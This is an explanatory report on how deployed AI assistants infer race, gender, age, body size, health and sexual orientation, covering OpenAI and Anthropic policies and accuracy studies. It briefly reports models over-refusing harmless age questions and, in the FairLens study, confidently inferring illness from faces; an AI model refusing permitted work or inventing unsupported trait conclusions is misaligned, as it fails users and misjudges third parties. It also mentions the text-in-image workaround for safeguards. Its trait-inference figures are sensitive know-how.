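# Where deployed AI assistants draw the line on inferring personal traits

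## What counts as inferring a personal trait?

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks when people ask in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta's Meta AI and xAI's Grok. They accept photos and documents as well as typed questions, and several hold spoken conversations. A user can therefore give an assistant a picture of a neighbour, a recording of a job applicant or a page of somebody's letters, and ask what the person is like.

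The personal traits considered here are race, gender, age, body size, health and sexual orientation. An assistant infers one of these traits when it concludes that a person has it although neither the person nor the material states it. Companies restrict these inferences in their rules for customers and in how they train their models. To do so, they need some account of where inference begins, because an assistant that could not talk about people's appearance at all would be of little use for describing photos of people.

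### Describing, inferring and identifying

Describing a person means reporting what the material contains, such as grey hair, a walking stick or a hoarse voice. Inferring means drawing a conclusion about the person from those details, such as that they are over seventy or ill. Identifying means naming someone, or deciding that two pictures show the same person. An assistant can do any of these without the others. For example, it can describe a stranger's face in detail without knowing whose it is, or recognise a celebrity without inferring anything about their health.

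OpenAI had to separate describing people from identifying them early on, when it worked with Be My Eyes, which builds tools for blind people. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a report on the safety tests and safeguards for its first widely available model that could take in images, describes this work. Blind testers asked to know the facial features of people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. Sighted people can get this information by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror. OpenAI responded by working on a way for the app to describe faces and people without naming anyone.

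Whether an assistant should identify someone depends largely on whether the material itself gives the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers a model that can also listen and speak. If an unknown voice recites "four score and seven years ago", the model should name Abraham Lincoln as the speaker of those words, because the quotation is enough to identify him. If a celebrity reads out a random sentence, the model should decline to say who is talking, because it would have only the voice to go on. The same distinction applies to traits. If a man says on a recording that he is seventy-one, an assistant that repeats his age has inferred nothing, but one that puts him in his seventies because his voice shakes has made an inference.

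### One photo, six questions

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a woman at a street market. She has an insulin pump on her upper arm and a rainbow badge on her shirt. The user asks what is on her arm, whether she has diabetes, how old she is, what race she is, whether she is overweight and whether she is gay.

A small plastic pod is visible, stuck to the woman's arm. Calling it an insulin pump takes some knowledge, since glucose sensors can look much the same and people wear them in the same place. But that knowledge is about devices, and the assistant has not yet concluded anything about the woman.

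She very probably has diabetes, because insulin pumps exist to treat it and hardly anyone else has a reason to wear one. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the pod is an insulin pump. If it is a glucose sensor, the case is weaker, because some people without diabetes wear those out of interest in their diet. This already poses a difficulty for any rule that allows description but forbids inference about health. Most users who learn that the device is an insulin pump will infer diabetes themselves, so an assistant that names the pump but declines the question about diabetes withholds very little.

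The evidence for a woman's age in a photo is spread across her face, hair, hands and posture, and no single feature settles it. Many photos support a range, such as "probably in her thirties", but none supports an age as exact as "thirty-four". Make-up, lighting or a hard year can make even the range wrong.

Race is difficult to infer for a different reason. The photo shows the woman's skin tone, hair and features, and an observer may be fairly confident how other people would classify her. But race depends partly on how people describe themselves, and the categories differ between countries, so the same woman might belong to one group in Brazil and another in the United States. A sharper photo would not resolve this. An assistant could say that her skin is light brown without inferring her race, although a user who wanted a racial label may treat the answer as one.

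"Overweight" can be an everyday word or a medical one. In the medical sense it means a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 25 or more. The photo shows neither the woman's exact height nor her weight. The threshold is about 68 kilograms if she is 1.65 metres tall and about 74 if she is 1.72 metres tall, so misjudging her height by seven centimetres shifts it by six kilograms. An observer must also guess her weight, and loose clothes and a wide-angle lens add further errors. A photo can still support a conclusion about someone far from the threshold, but usually not about someone near it, as a great many people are.

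That leaves the question of whether she is gay. The badge is the only deliberate signal in the picture, and it signals support. Gay women wear rainbow badges, but so do their friends and parents, and teachers or nurses who want to seem approachable. Even if the badge makes it more likely that she is gay, it may not settle the question. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 women are gay, and that a fifth of the gay women and a fiftieth of the others wear a badge. Gay women are then ten times as likely to wear one, but the wearers are 10 gay women and 19 others, so about two in three are not gay. The case would be different if the badge had the words "lesbian and proud" on it, because she would then have stated her orientation herself.

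The evidence weakens from the pump to the badge, but the answers do not become more private at the same rate. Diabetes is the best supported of the five traits, and it is also a medical condition, which she may not want a stranger to discuss. A rule can address how well the evidence supports an answer or how much harm the answer could do, which are separate matters.

### Ungrounded inference and sensitive trait attribution

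OpenAI distinguishes ungrounded inferences from sensitive trait attributions. An ungrounded inference is a conclusion about a person that the supplied image, audio or text cannot support, such as how intelligent someone is based on a recording of their voice. A sensitive trait attribution is a conclusion about a sensitive trait that the material could plausibly reveal, such as a speaker's accent. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences and to hedge sensitive trait attributions, so it would say that a speaker sounds British rather than that they are British.

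Whether OpenAI classes an inference as ungrounded or sensitive depends on the medium as well as the trait. For audio, its list of ungrounded inferences includes race, gender identity, sexual preference, religious beliefs and criminal history. For images, it gave race and age as examples of sensitive traits, a separate category from ungrounded inferences. This makes sense, because a face carries more information than a voice about how others would classify a person's race. A statement such as "the company treats race as ungrounded" is therefore incomplete without the medium.

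The user's text can matter too. For GPT-4V, OpenAI counted an inference as ungrounded when neither the image nor the accompanying text justified it. If the user had written "this is my wife, who came out at nineteen" alongside the market photo, the assistant could describe the woman as gay without inferring anything, though it would be relying on the user's claim.

The definitions are easy to apply to some traits in the market photo. The pump could plausibly reveal diabetes, while sexual orientation cannot be established from the badge. Traits between these two cases are harder to classify. In OpenAI's audio definitions, an ungrounded inference "could not be determined" from the recording alone, while a sensitive trait "could plausibly be determined" from it. OpenAI does not say there how probable a conclusion must be to count as plausible. Two careful people could agree on everything visible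 in the photo and still disagree about whether "overweight" is grounded.

### Third parties, users and silent inferences

The woman in the market is a third party who may not know the conversation is taking place and has no chance to correct a mistake. Inferences about the user are different because the user is present and may well have asked for them, for example by uploading a selfie and asking how old they look.

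An assistant generally can't check that a selfie shows the person who uploaded it, so a rule that lets it infer more from users' own pictures can be exploited by anyone who writes "this is me" under a picture of somebody else. In a spoken conversation, the speaker is usually the user, but people also play recordings of others, and OpenAI's audio definitions refer simply to "a speaker".

An assistant can also infer things about its user without a photo or a recording. People reveal details in passing, by mentioning a school timetable, a prescription or a husband, and some products have a memory feature that carries such details from one conversation to the next. An assistant may state what it has inferred or use it without saying so. If a user asks for a running plan and mentions two grandchildren, the assistant might write that it has assumed an older runner, or it might just schedule more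 rest days. Stating the assumption lets the user dispute something they might otherwise never notice.

People often want an assistant to use context silently, and OpenAI has made this part of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026 and introduced the new version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the changes as saying that the model should adjust to a user's history without overgeneralising from it or revealing private information, and should use the information silently or naturally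 where possible.

That guidance covers intentions and preferences, not traits such as age or illness. But messages that show what a user wants often also hint at such traits, as when the user who wants a running plan mentions grandchildren. A model that declines to answer any question about a user's age can still tailor its advice to the age the user's messages suggest, because a refusal only limits what the model states.

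### Three places to set the line

A company can restrict trait inference in its usage policy, in the model or in the product around the model.

A usage policy sets rules for what customers and users may do with a company's products. Like the terms of a contract, it applies to people, who may lose access if they break the rules, and its wording does not by itself change a model's answers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbids using the company's services to evaluate or classify individuals based on their personal traits or biometric data, and the ban includes "inferring sensitive attributes". Biometric categorisation is a narrower legal term for sorting people into groups by bodily data such as a face or a voice.

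The model's own behaviour comes from training and from instructions. After the model learns from a large body of text and images, the company trains it further on examples of the desired answers, which can include refusals and hedged answers. Instructions come later, as text that the company or a developer places before the user's messages. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company's models should rank instructions. Under that ranking, developers and users may change default rules but not fixed ones. The developer of a dating app could therefore tell the model never to comment on anyone's age.

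Product filters are separate programs that check what goes into the model or what comes out of it. For GPT-4V, OpenAI used software to read printed text in uploaded images and scored that text for harmful content, so that users could not get around the safeguards by writing a forbidden request in a picture. For spoken conversations, OpenAI added a classifier that compares the model's voice with a list of approved voices and blocks the output if the voice does not match. Neither filter concerns personal traits, but a company could build a similar one that does, for example by blocking any answer that labels the race of a person in an uploaded photo.

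These layers can conflict even when no one has been careless. A policy covers what a person does, but the model has access only to the conversation. OpenAI concedes that the assistant rarely has full information about the user's situation or what will happen to its answer afterwards. For example, a recruiter might ask for a plain description of each of 400 applicants' photos and then sort the applicants by apparent race. That would break the policy, even though the model had written only ordinary descriptions.

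A model trained to refuse questions about age in photos may also refuse harmless ones, such as a museum cataloguer asking roughly how old the sitter is in a portrait photograph from 1890. When OpenAI launched GPT-4V, it called the model's refusals about people in images "fairly broad but imperfect". OpenAI may grant particular partners exceptions to some of its usage rules, case by case, but an exception does not retrain the model the partner will use, so the model may still refuse.

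In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, since superseded, OpenAI (2025) told its models to help with limited requests to translate, summarise or classify material that the user had provided, even where the result would otherwise count as sensitive. OpenAI reasoned that a person who already has the material gains little from having it rearranged. The permission covered only what was in the user's input, so it would include sorting a folder of letters by the diagnoses written in them, but not guessing at diagnoses that the letters never mention. A user who sorted people by their stated diagnoses in order to profile them could still violate a usage policy like the present one. OpenAI left room for this in the same passage, where it said it might apply further precautions "at a system level", outside the model.

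Finally, a model may not do what its maker has written down. The Model Spec usually describes behaviour OpenAI is aiming for up to three months ahead, so training can lag behind the text. Training can also produce behaviour that nobody intended, and it cannot cover every situation. A model that learned to refuse questions about faces may or may not refuse a question about a badge.

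## How accurately can models infer these traits?

If a model could only guess at a trait, refusing to infer it withholds little information. When models answer questions about portrait photos, their gender labels usually match those people give, and their age estimates are off by five or six years on average. Systems built for the task can roughly estimate body size. A classifier for health or sexual orientation can score well in a study even though most of the people it would flag in a real population lack the trait. All of these figures depend on what the researchers counted as correct. For race and gender, that was often the judgment of someone who had looked at the same photo.

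### Everyday videos

Users upload plenty of material in which the person who made it hardly appears. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had posted online. They asked several vision-language models (which take images and text and answer in text) to infer the gender and age band of each video's maker, along with details such as income and occupation. Sixty people did the same task. Both the models and the people could answer "unknown".

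| Who guessed | Gender: right when answered | Gender: no answer | Age band: right when answered | Age band: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max, whole video | 79% | 26% | 50% | 19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whole video | 78% | 43% | 55% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, sampled frames | 78% | 43% | 73% | 34% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, single frames | 88% | 86% | 66% | 77% |

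If missing answers count as wrong, none of the models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison did as well as the people on gender or age, although the paper calls the models' ability superhuman. The models skipped many videos, while the people always gave a gender and an age. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right in 88% of its answers about gender from single frames, but it answered so seldom that it was right for only about 12% of all frames. Counting missing answers as wrong is harsh, since Qwen-VL-Max could have reached about 72% on gender by guessing at random for the videos it skipped. The models, all much less capable than today's, seem roughly as accurate as the people on these two traits. The people were also a weak standard, since their average age was 23 and they barely agreed with one another.

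Average accuracy across all the attributes rose from 12% in videos where people were on screen least to 39% in videos where they were on screen most. The models got the age band right in 80% of fashion videos and 22% of travel videos. Some of their reasoning was unrelated to anyone's body. For example, one model inferred that a video's maker was a woman partly because the camera moved slowly over stone railings and reflections in water, a style it associated with women. Such a guess may be correct, but it relies on a stereotype.

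### Age in photos

Age is the easiest of the six traits to check, because a guess can be compared with a date of birth. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery*, tested 12 general-purpose models and 22 specialist age estimators on 1,100 photos each. The general-purpose models were off by 5.7 years on average and the specialists by 9.9, although nobody had trained the general-purpose models specifically for the task. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest average error, at 4.3 years. The average error was 5.2 years for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 5.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.2 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 6.7 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Ren and colleagues ran these tests in February 2026, and several of the companies have released stronger models since. They instructed the models to reply with only a number, so the results do not show how often an assistant would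 refuse or hedge in an ordinary conversation.

An average error of five years is small enough to support a guess like "probably in her thirties", but it can put someone near a legal age threshold on the wrong side of it. The general-purpose models for which Ren and colleagues list results at age 18 mistook 16% to 29% of minors for adults and at most 4% of adults for minors. Even the best models were off by 5 to 10 years for children under five and people over 65.

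A model can also estimate someone's age by recognising who they are instead of judging how old they look. In *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*, Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026) showed Google's Gemma 3 a photo of the actor Will Smith at 32. The model estimated his age as 50, close to his age when its training data ended, and gave the same answer after the researchers covered the picture in heavy visual noise. It had apparently recognised him and recalled his age. The researchers call this the identity shortcut, and they estimate that it shifted Gemini 3 Flash's age estimates for recognised celebrities by almost a year and a half on average.

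The shortcut also affects estimates for strangers, because models sometimes mistake them for somebody famous. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 showed internal signs of using it on 18% of photos from recent videos of people it could not have learned to recognise. Imgrund and colleagues found that telling models to ignore who the person was made no difference, but suppressing the shortcut by adjusting the models' internal activity reduced average errors by about 11%. Because 600 of the 1,100 photos Ren and colleagues used came from collections of celebrity pictures, estimates from a user's photo of a neighbour may be more or less accurate than their averages suggest.

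### Gender: agreement and truth

On clear photos, models almost always agree with gender labels. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) reports that every model in the study matched human annotators' view of a person's gender in over 94% of images. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) gives a figure of around 99.9% for most models on a set of celebrity portraits. The researchers in that experiment trained small classifiers on the models' internal representations of each photo instead of asking the models questions, so a model can contain this information whether or not it will state it.

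These scores measure agreement with a label of "man" or "woman", which may differ from how the person identifies. An average can hide errors on people for whom it differs. If 1 in 100 people in a dataset were transgender and a classifier got every one of them wrong, it could still score 99%. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) describes 2019 tests in which commercial face-analysis services did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all. It also cites a 2018 audit in which such services misjudged the gender of up to 34.7% of dark-skinned women but only 0.8% of white men. Later models have higher average accuracy, but a better camera or a larger model cannot detect a gender identity that a person's appearance does not express.

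### Race: agreement and truth

The same difficulty is greater for race, because there are several kinds of race label. FairFace, a widely used collection of face photos, takes its race labels from people who looked at the pictures, so a model's accuracy on FairFace measures how well it predicts viewers' judgments. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) calls race judged this way "observed race" and distinguishes it from the race a person selects on a form, the person's own sense of identity, and the race the person believes others see.

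High scores can also depend on leaving out difficult cases. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that two classifiers identified race correctly in 95–96% of 1,832 AI-generated faces. Since the faces belonged to no real people, the "correct" race was the one the researchers had requested from the image generator. They had also dropped the Middle Eastern and Latino categories because earlier studies had found that classifiers often confuse them with others. Accuracy can also be very low for groups that remain in a test. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, tested six models of a newer design, which fill in an answer over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. On FairFace photos, accuracy fell to nearly zero for under-represented racial groups.

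Asking people their race is an obvious improvement, but their answers are not fixed facts either. *UFPR-PEs* (2026) describes a Brazilian face collection that uses the race or colour politicians declared in official records, and warns that electoral quotas and public funding may influence what they declare. The categories are also a choice, and *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) states that no set of categories can be objectively valid.

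People often disagree about whether a photo reveals race. In *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026) compiled 6,736 images to measure how much private information pictures expose. They asked whether each of 22 attributes could be inferred, rather than what the attribute was, so that models would not refuse. On a sample of 65 images, human annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time about medical information, but only 55–68% of the time about race or ethnicity, emotional state and lifestyle. Random yes-or-no answers would agree 50% of the time. Models marked race as inferable about 25% less often than people did, and race was the only attribute they consistently under-marked. The study gives no accuracy figure for race because it concerns whether an inference is possible.

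*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Flash on 1,000 local elected officials in the United States, giving it only their names and cities. Its answers matched verified race labels for 90.4% of them, a better result than an earlier method had achieved with both names and photos. About 65% of the officials were white, so always answering "white" would have scored about 65%. Gemini may also have memorized information about some of the officials from news or campaign pages. If so, its lead over a standard statistical method should have been larger for officials than for ordinary voters, but it was smaller.

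### Body size and health

The best evidence on body size comes from purpose-built systems. For *Digital Scale* (2025), Manichand, Deuber and colleagues trained a network on photos from 25,353 members of a weight-loss programme, who had reported their own height and photographed their scales. The network's estimates of body mass index were off by an average of 2.56 points from full-body photos and 3.66 points from faces alone, equivalent to about 7 and 10 kilograms.

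The "overweight" range runs from a BMI of 25 to 30, so the average error from a full-body photo is half the width of the range. For the woman in the market photo, an error of seven kilograms could easily put her in the wrong category. The study's conditions were also easier than those in a street market, because participants stood facing the camera and the researchers removed photos with unusual poses. When they tested the network on a different collection of photos without retraining it, its average error rose from 7.9% to 13%.

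No single accuracy figure applies to all health conditions. Some show measurable signs in body shape. *Seeing beyond BMI* (Zhou and Metwally, 2026) describes PhotoScan, a Google research system that estimates how much body fat a person has and where it sits. The researchers used those estimates to predict insulin resistance, which often precedes type 2 diabetes by years, in a group of 132 people.

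The study reports accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Basic facts such as age, sex and body mass index gave an AUC of 0.692. Adding the photo estimates raised it to 0.760, close to the 0.773 from adding a clinical body scan. Photos therefore contain some information about a condition nobody can see directly, though in this study the basic facts accounted for most of the improvement over guessing.

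A general-purpose model that receives only a face has much less information, but it may answer anyway. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested each model on over 100,000 combinations of face photo and question, including questions that no photo could answer. The models routinely inferred illness, dangerousness or a profession from the face when they should have abstained. The weakest model did so on 99% of the unanswerable questions. A confident answer about someone's health is therefore poor evidence that the photo contained anything relevant.

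### Sexual orientation and dating photos

The best-known study of sexual orientation and faces, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018), predates today's assistants. Wang and Kosinski used 35,326 photos from an American dating site and labeled each person's orientation by the gender of the partners they were seeking. A face-recognition network converted the photos into numbers, and a simple classifier learned to predict orientation from those numbers.

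Wang and Kosinski's classifier picked out the gay man 81% of the time when given one photo of a gay man and one of a straight man, and it scored 71% on the same task for women. Human judges scored 61% for men and 54% for women. With five photos of each person, the classifier reached 91% for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski argued that part of the signal came from face shape, which they linked to a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation.

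Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018) replied in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* with a survey of 8,000 Americans. Gay and straight respondents differed in how often they wore make-up, glasses or facial hair. Straight men were also more likely to photograph themselves from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger. Answers to a few yes-or-no questions about such habits predicted orientation nearly as well as the classifier had from one photo. On this account, the classifier relied on grooming, pose and camera angle.

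Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, tested both positions on 20,910 new photos from dating sites. A network similar to the original scored 68% for men and 77% for women. Another model, given only heavily blurred faces that retained little more than brightness and colour, still scored 63% and 72%. That supports the critics' view that much of the signal need not come from facial structure. But Leuner found no link between head angle and sexual orientation, which counts against one part of their explanation. None of these studies separates the face from its presentation well enough to show how much each contributes. All the classifiers were also trained on dating photos, which people choose to attract particular partners. Ordinary photos may contain much less of that signal.

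### Why accuracy on balanced pairs misleads

A classifier that scores 81% on pairs can still be wrong about most of the men it calls gay in the general population. Each pair contains exactly one gay man, so half of the men in the test are gay. The share is far smaller in the general population, so false alarms can outnumber correct calls, as they did with the rainbow badge.

Suppose 5% of 10,000 people are gay. A classifier has 80% sensitivity (it flags 80% of the gay people) and 80% specificity (it leaves 80% of the others unflagged).

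- Gay people flagged: 0.80 × 500 = 400
- Other people flagged: 0.20 × 9,500 = 1,900
- Share of flagged people who are gay: 400 ÷ (400 + 1,900) = 17.4%

Roughly five of every six people the classifier flags as gay are not gay. In a group that was half gay, about 80% of the people it flagged would be gay. Its overall accuracy among the 10,000 people is also 80%, which is worse than the 95% it would get by calling nobody gay.

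Testing a classifier on pairs also overstates how well it judges individuals, because comparing two people is easier than judging one alone. If the classifier's scores for gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, 81% accuracy on pairs corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 73% each. If 5% of the men tested were gay, about 12% of the men it labeled gay would actually be gay. AUC also measures accuracy on pairs, so the figures for insulin resistance need the same caution.

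Wang and Kosinski also ran a more realistic test. Using five photos of each man, the classifier selected the 100 it rated most likely to be gay from a group of 1,000, of whom about 70 were gay. Forty-seven of the 100 were gay. Random selection would have found about seven, but the classifier was still wrong about more than half of the men it selected.

### Writing and speech

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well language models could infer eight attributes, including age and sex, from the posts of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4, the best of the models, was right about 85% of the time with one guess and 95% with three. Human annotators had supplied the labels by reading the profiles, so the result shows that GPT-4 could match careful readers at a fraction of the cost, but not that it could profile a user whose posts gave those readers no clues.

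*Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to images. The best model reached 77.6% accuracy on images posted on Reddit, many of which did not show the person who posted them. Objects in a room can reveal personal traits even when no face is visible, so a safeguard that checks only for faces will miss some of these inferences.

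Scores on collections of posts have moved little since 2023, though the comparison is rough because the datasets differ. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.7% on eight attributes of invented users and 84.6% on PANDORA, a collection of real Reddit posts. The main advance is that the system can identify the posts behind more than 98% of its conclusions, which would help users who want to delete revealing posts.

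Short stretches of speech are much less revealing once transcribed. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave models podcast transcripts and asked whether two speakers were the same sex or in the same age group. At the threshold where false matches and missed matches were equally common, GPT-5-mini's error rate for sex was about 38%, against 50% for guessing. For age, the models did hardly better than chance. Reddit users often describe their lives over hundreds of posts, whereas a few minutes of a podcast may contain nothing about the speaker.

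The recordings themselves carried far more information. In a sample of 50 recordings, software that analyzed the voices agreed with the majority of three human listeners on the speaker's sex 98% of the time, but on age only 64% of the time. The listeners judged how a speaker sounded, and nobody asked the speakers how they identified, so the result is consistent with OpenAI's decision to treat gender identity as something a voice cannot establish.

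### Signals that people cannot see

People cannot always identify the clues that models use to infer traits from medical images, whereas readers can usually follow a clue in someone's writing once it is pointed out. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 from X-rays, on a task that doctors cannot do. The obvious explanations accounted for little of this accuracy. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the pattern of diseases gave 0.61. The networks could still predict race after the researchers had filtered the images so heavily that human experts no longer recognised them as X-rays.

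Part of the signal may come from the equipment rather than the patient. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias* (Lotter, 2024) found that the way hospitals take and process the images affects what networks predict about race. Being able to predict race from an X-ray does not make race a biological fact, just as being able to predict it from a postcode would not. These networks were specially trained, and an assistant that reads an X-ray may not pick up the same signal. But a company that asked its staff what they could see in an image, and used their answers to decide which traits can be inferred from it, would have missed race.

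## What do the vendors' written policies prohibit?

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict trait inference in their usage policies. OpenAI uses general wording that could cover all six traits. Anthropic names only two of the six, race and sexual orientation, and restricts only inferences from bodily data such as faces and voices. Neither company prohibits asking for a plain description of how someone looks.

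Other companies' rules may differ just as much. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in November 2025, and found that the restrictions varied substantially in strictness and specificity. OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording is therefore no guide to the policies of Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, which the comparison below leaves out.

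### General words and a fixed list

OpenAI's current policy took effect on 20 November 2026. It bans "evaluation or classification of individuals", and the ban covers social behaviour, personal traits and biometric data. OpenAI gives social scoring, profiling and "inferring sensitive attributes" as examples. The policy does not list the sensitive attributes, so customers have to work out for themselves whether age or weight counts as one.

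Taken literally, the clause is broad enough to cover a manager who asks ChatGPT for help with an employee's annual review, since the manager is evaluating an individual based on behaviour. OpenAI presumably does not mean to forbid this, because the same policy allows high-stakes actions in employment if a human reviews them. The examples suggest OpenAI had in mind people who score, profile or sort others, but a user who asks how old a passer-by looks is also classifying someone, in a small way.

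OpenAI's clause covers classifying people by a known trait as well as inferring one. It applies to a company that sorts applicants by the race they gave on a form, and also to one that guesses people's race from photos.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November. Its main clause on inference applies only to biometric systems. Customers may not use Claude "as part of any biometric categorization system" that infers race, sex life, sexual orientation, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The list closely resembles one in the European Union's AI Act.

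For this clause to apply, the trait must be on the list, the evidence must be biometric, and Claude must be part of a system for categorising people. Gender, age, body size and health are not on the list. The rainbow badge in the market photo might suggest something about the woman's sexual orientation, but a badge is not biometric data. Names are not biometric data either, so a company could use Claude to infer race from names and cities, as researchers did for local officials with Gemini 3.0 Flash, without breaching this particular clause. Asking about one face probably does not count as using a "system", although Anthropic does not say how many people someone would have to categorise before it did.

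Neither policy defines biometric data, so an ordinary photo of a face might count on its own or only after software has measured the face. Vision-language models make this harder to settle because they do not produce a separate set of facial measurements.

The table shows whether each company's policy forbids inferring a trait. "Named" means the ban on inference lists the trait, "general words" means broader wording could cover it, and "absent" means the ban does not mention it. The last column lists other rules relevant to the trait.

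| Trait | OpenAI's ban on inference | Anthropic's ban on inference | Other relevant rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | General words | Named, for biometric data | Anthropic bans racial discrimination |
| Gender | General words | Absent | Anthropic bans gender discrimination |
| Age | General words | Absent | Anthropic bans exploiting people based on age |
| Body size | General words | Absent | Both restrict shaming people's bodies, OpenAI specifically for minors |
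| Health | General words | Absent | Both require human involvement in some medical uses |
| Sexual orientation | General words | Named, for biometric data | Anthropic bans discrimination based on sexual orientation |

*Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*, OpenAI's advice to European customers, tells them not to use biometric data to infer the same characteristics that Anthropic lists, including race and sexual orientation. It makes an exception for lawfully acquired data in settings such as authorised law enforcement. The advice explains what the law forbids, and customers must still follow OpenAI's broader usage policy.

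### Consent and other exemptions

The biometric clause in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is in a section on surveillance, censorship and law enforcement. That section ends by exempting "analysis or tracking that individuals have agreed to", such as fraud detection on a financial account and consumer apps that a user has opted into. An app that guesses its users' racial background from their selfies could therefore be acceptable if they had agreed to that specific analysis.

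The exemption applies only if the person Claude analyses has consented. If somebody else uploads the photo of the woman in the market, the exemption requires her consent, not the uploader's. This gives third parties some protection, but only if the customer is honest about who is in the photo. Anthropic doesn't say how specific the consent must be, or whether accepting an app's general terms is enough.

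OpenAI's classification clause has no exemption for consent. The omission looks deliberate, because two other items in the same list apply only when consent is missing. They bar customers from building facial recognition databases "without data subject consent" and from using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. On this reading, an app that classifies its users by race would break OpenAI's rules even if every user had asked for it.

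But in the sentence introducing that list, OpenAI objects to people who profile others' private or sensitive information "without their authorization", which implies that authorised profiling is acceptable. A few lines later, OpenAI lists profiling among the things that customers may never do. Perhaps it means two different kinds of profiling, but it does not distinguish them.

Anthropic also exempts aggregated or anonymised analysis, content moderation, authorised security research and journalism, among other activities, provided customers do not use them for the purposes that the section prohibits. Suppose a newspaper wants to know how many people of each race appear in a bank's advertisements. The project is journalism and would publish only a few percentages, but Claude would have to categorise individual faces by race to produce them, which the biometric clause forbids. The policy can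 be read as either allowing or prohibiting the project.

Academic researchers face a similar problem when they study bias, because they often need to label people by the trait they are studying. Muir and colleagues say that providers' terms complicate research in fields including computational social science and psychology.

Anthropic and OpenAI can both vary their rules for governments. Anthropic may write different restrictions into contracts with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires its own review and approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses. The published rules may therefore not apply as written to a police force or a ministry.

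### Body size: rules about judgement

Anthropic's policy forbids content that promotes a harmful ideal of weight or shape. This includes "shaming, ranking, or critiquing people's bodies" on the basis of size, such as putting five colleagues in order from best to worst figure, and presenting weight as a measure of somebody's worth or discipline. The policy does not mention estimating body size, and a user who asks Claude to estimate a man's body mass index from a photo asks for none of the prohibited content.

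Some requests fall in between. If a user uploads a picture of two friends and asks which is heavier, the answer is an estimate, but it also ranks them by size. The clause does not exempt users' own bodies, so a bodybuilder who wants frank criticism before a competition is asking for a critique based on shape. Whether this request breaks the rule probably depends on whether the answer promotes a harmful ideal, because Anthropic gives critiquing as an example of promoting such ideals.

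OpenAI's specific rule on bodies applies only to minors. Customers may not use its services for "shaming or otherwise stigmatizing the body type or appearance of minors", or to promote unhealthy dieting or exercise to minors. For adults, OpenAI relies on its bans on harassment and on promoting disordered eating. Its general clause on classification might also cover weight estimates, if weight counts as a sensitive attribute.

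Both companies seem to regard humiliation and disordered eating as the main dangers here, which is reasonable, but an estimate can also do harm without insulting anyone. An insurer could estimate applicants' weight from their photos and charge some of them more. Anthropic addresses this outside its rules on bodies, by requiring a qualified person to review recommendations on insurance pricing and the insurer to tell applicants that it used AI. An inaccurate estimate could still count against an applicant if the reviewer failed to question it.

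### Health: rules about who checks the answer

Anthropic allows customers to use Claude for medical diagnosis, but it classes this use as high-risk and requires "a qualified person" to take responsibility for the result. That person must have relevant training or experience, and a licence where the law requires one for the activity. They must be able to change Claude's recommendation and must review it before anyone passes it on as advice or uses it to carry out a decision. The recipient must also be told that the advice came from AI.

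If a clinic's app uses Claude to diagnose skin conditions from patients' photos, Anthropic requires a dermatologist to check each diagnosis before the patient sees it. Anthropic doesn't require this check for general information about a skin condition, wellness content on subjects such as sleep and exercise, or help understanding a diagnosis a doctor has already given.

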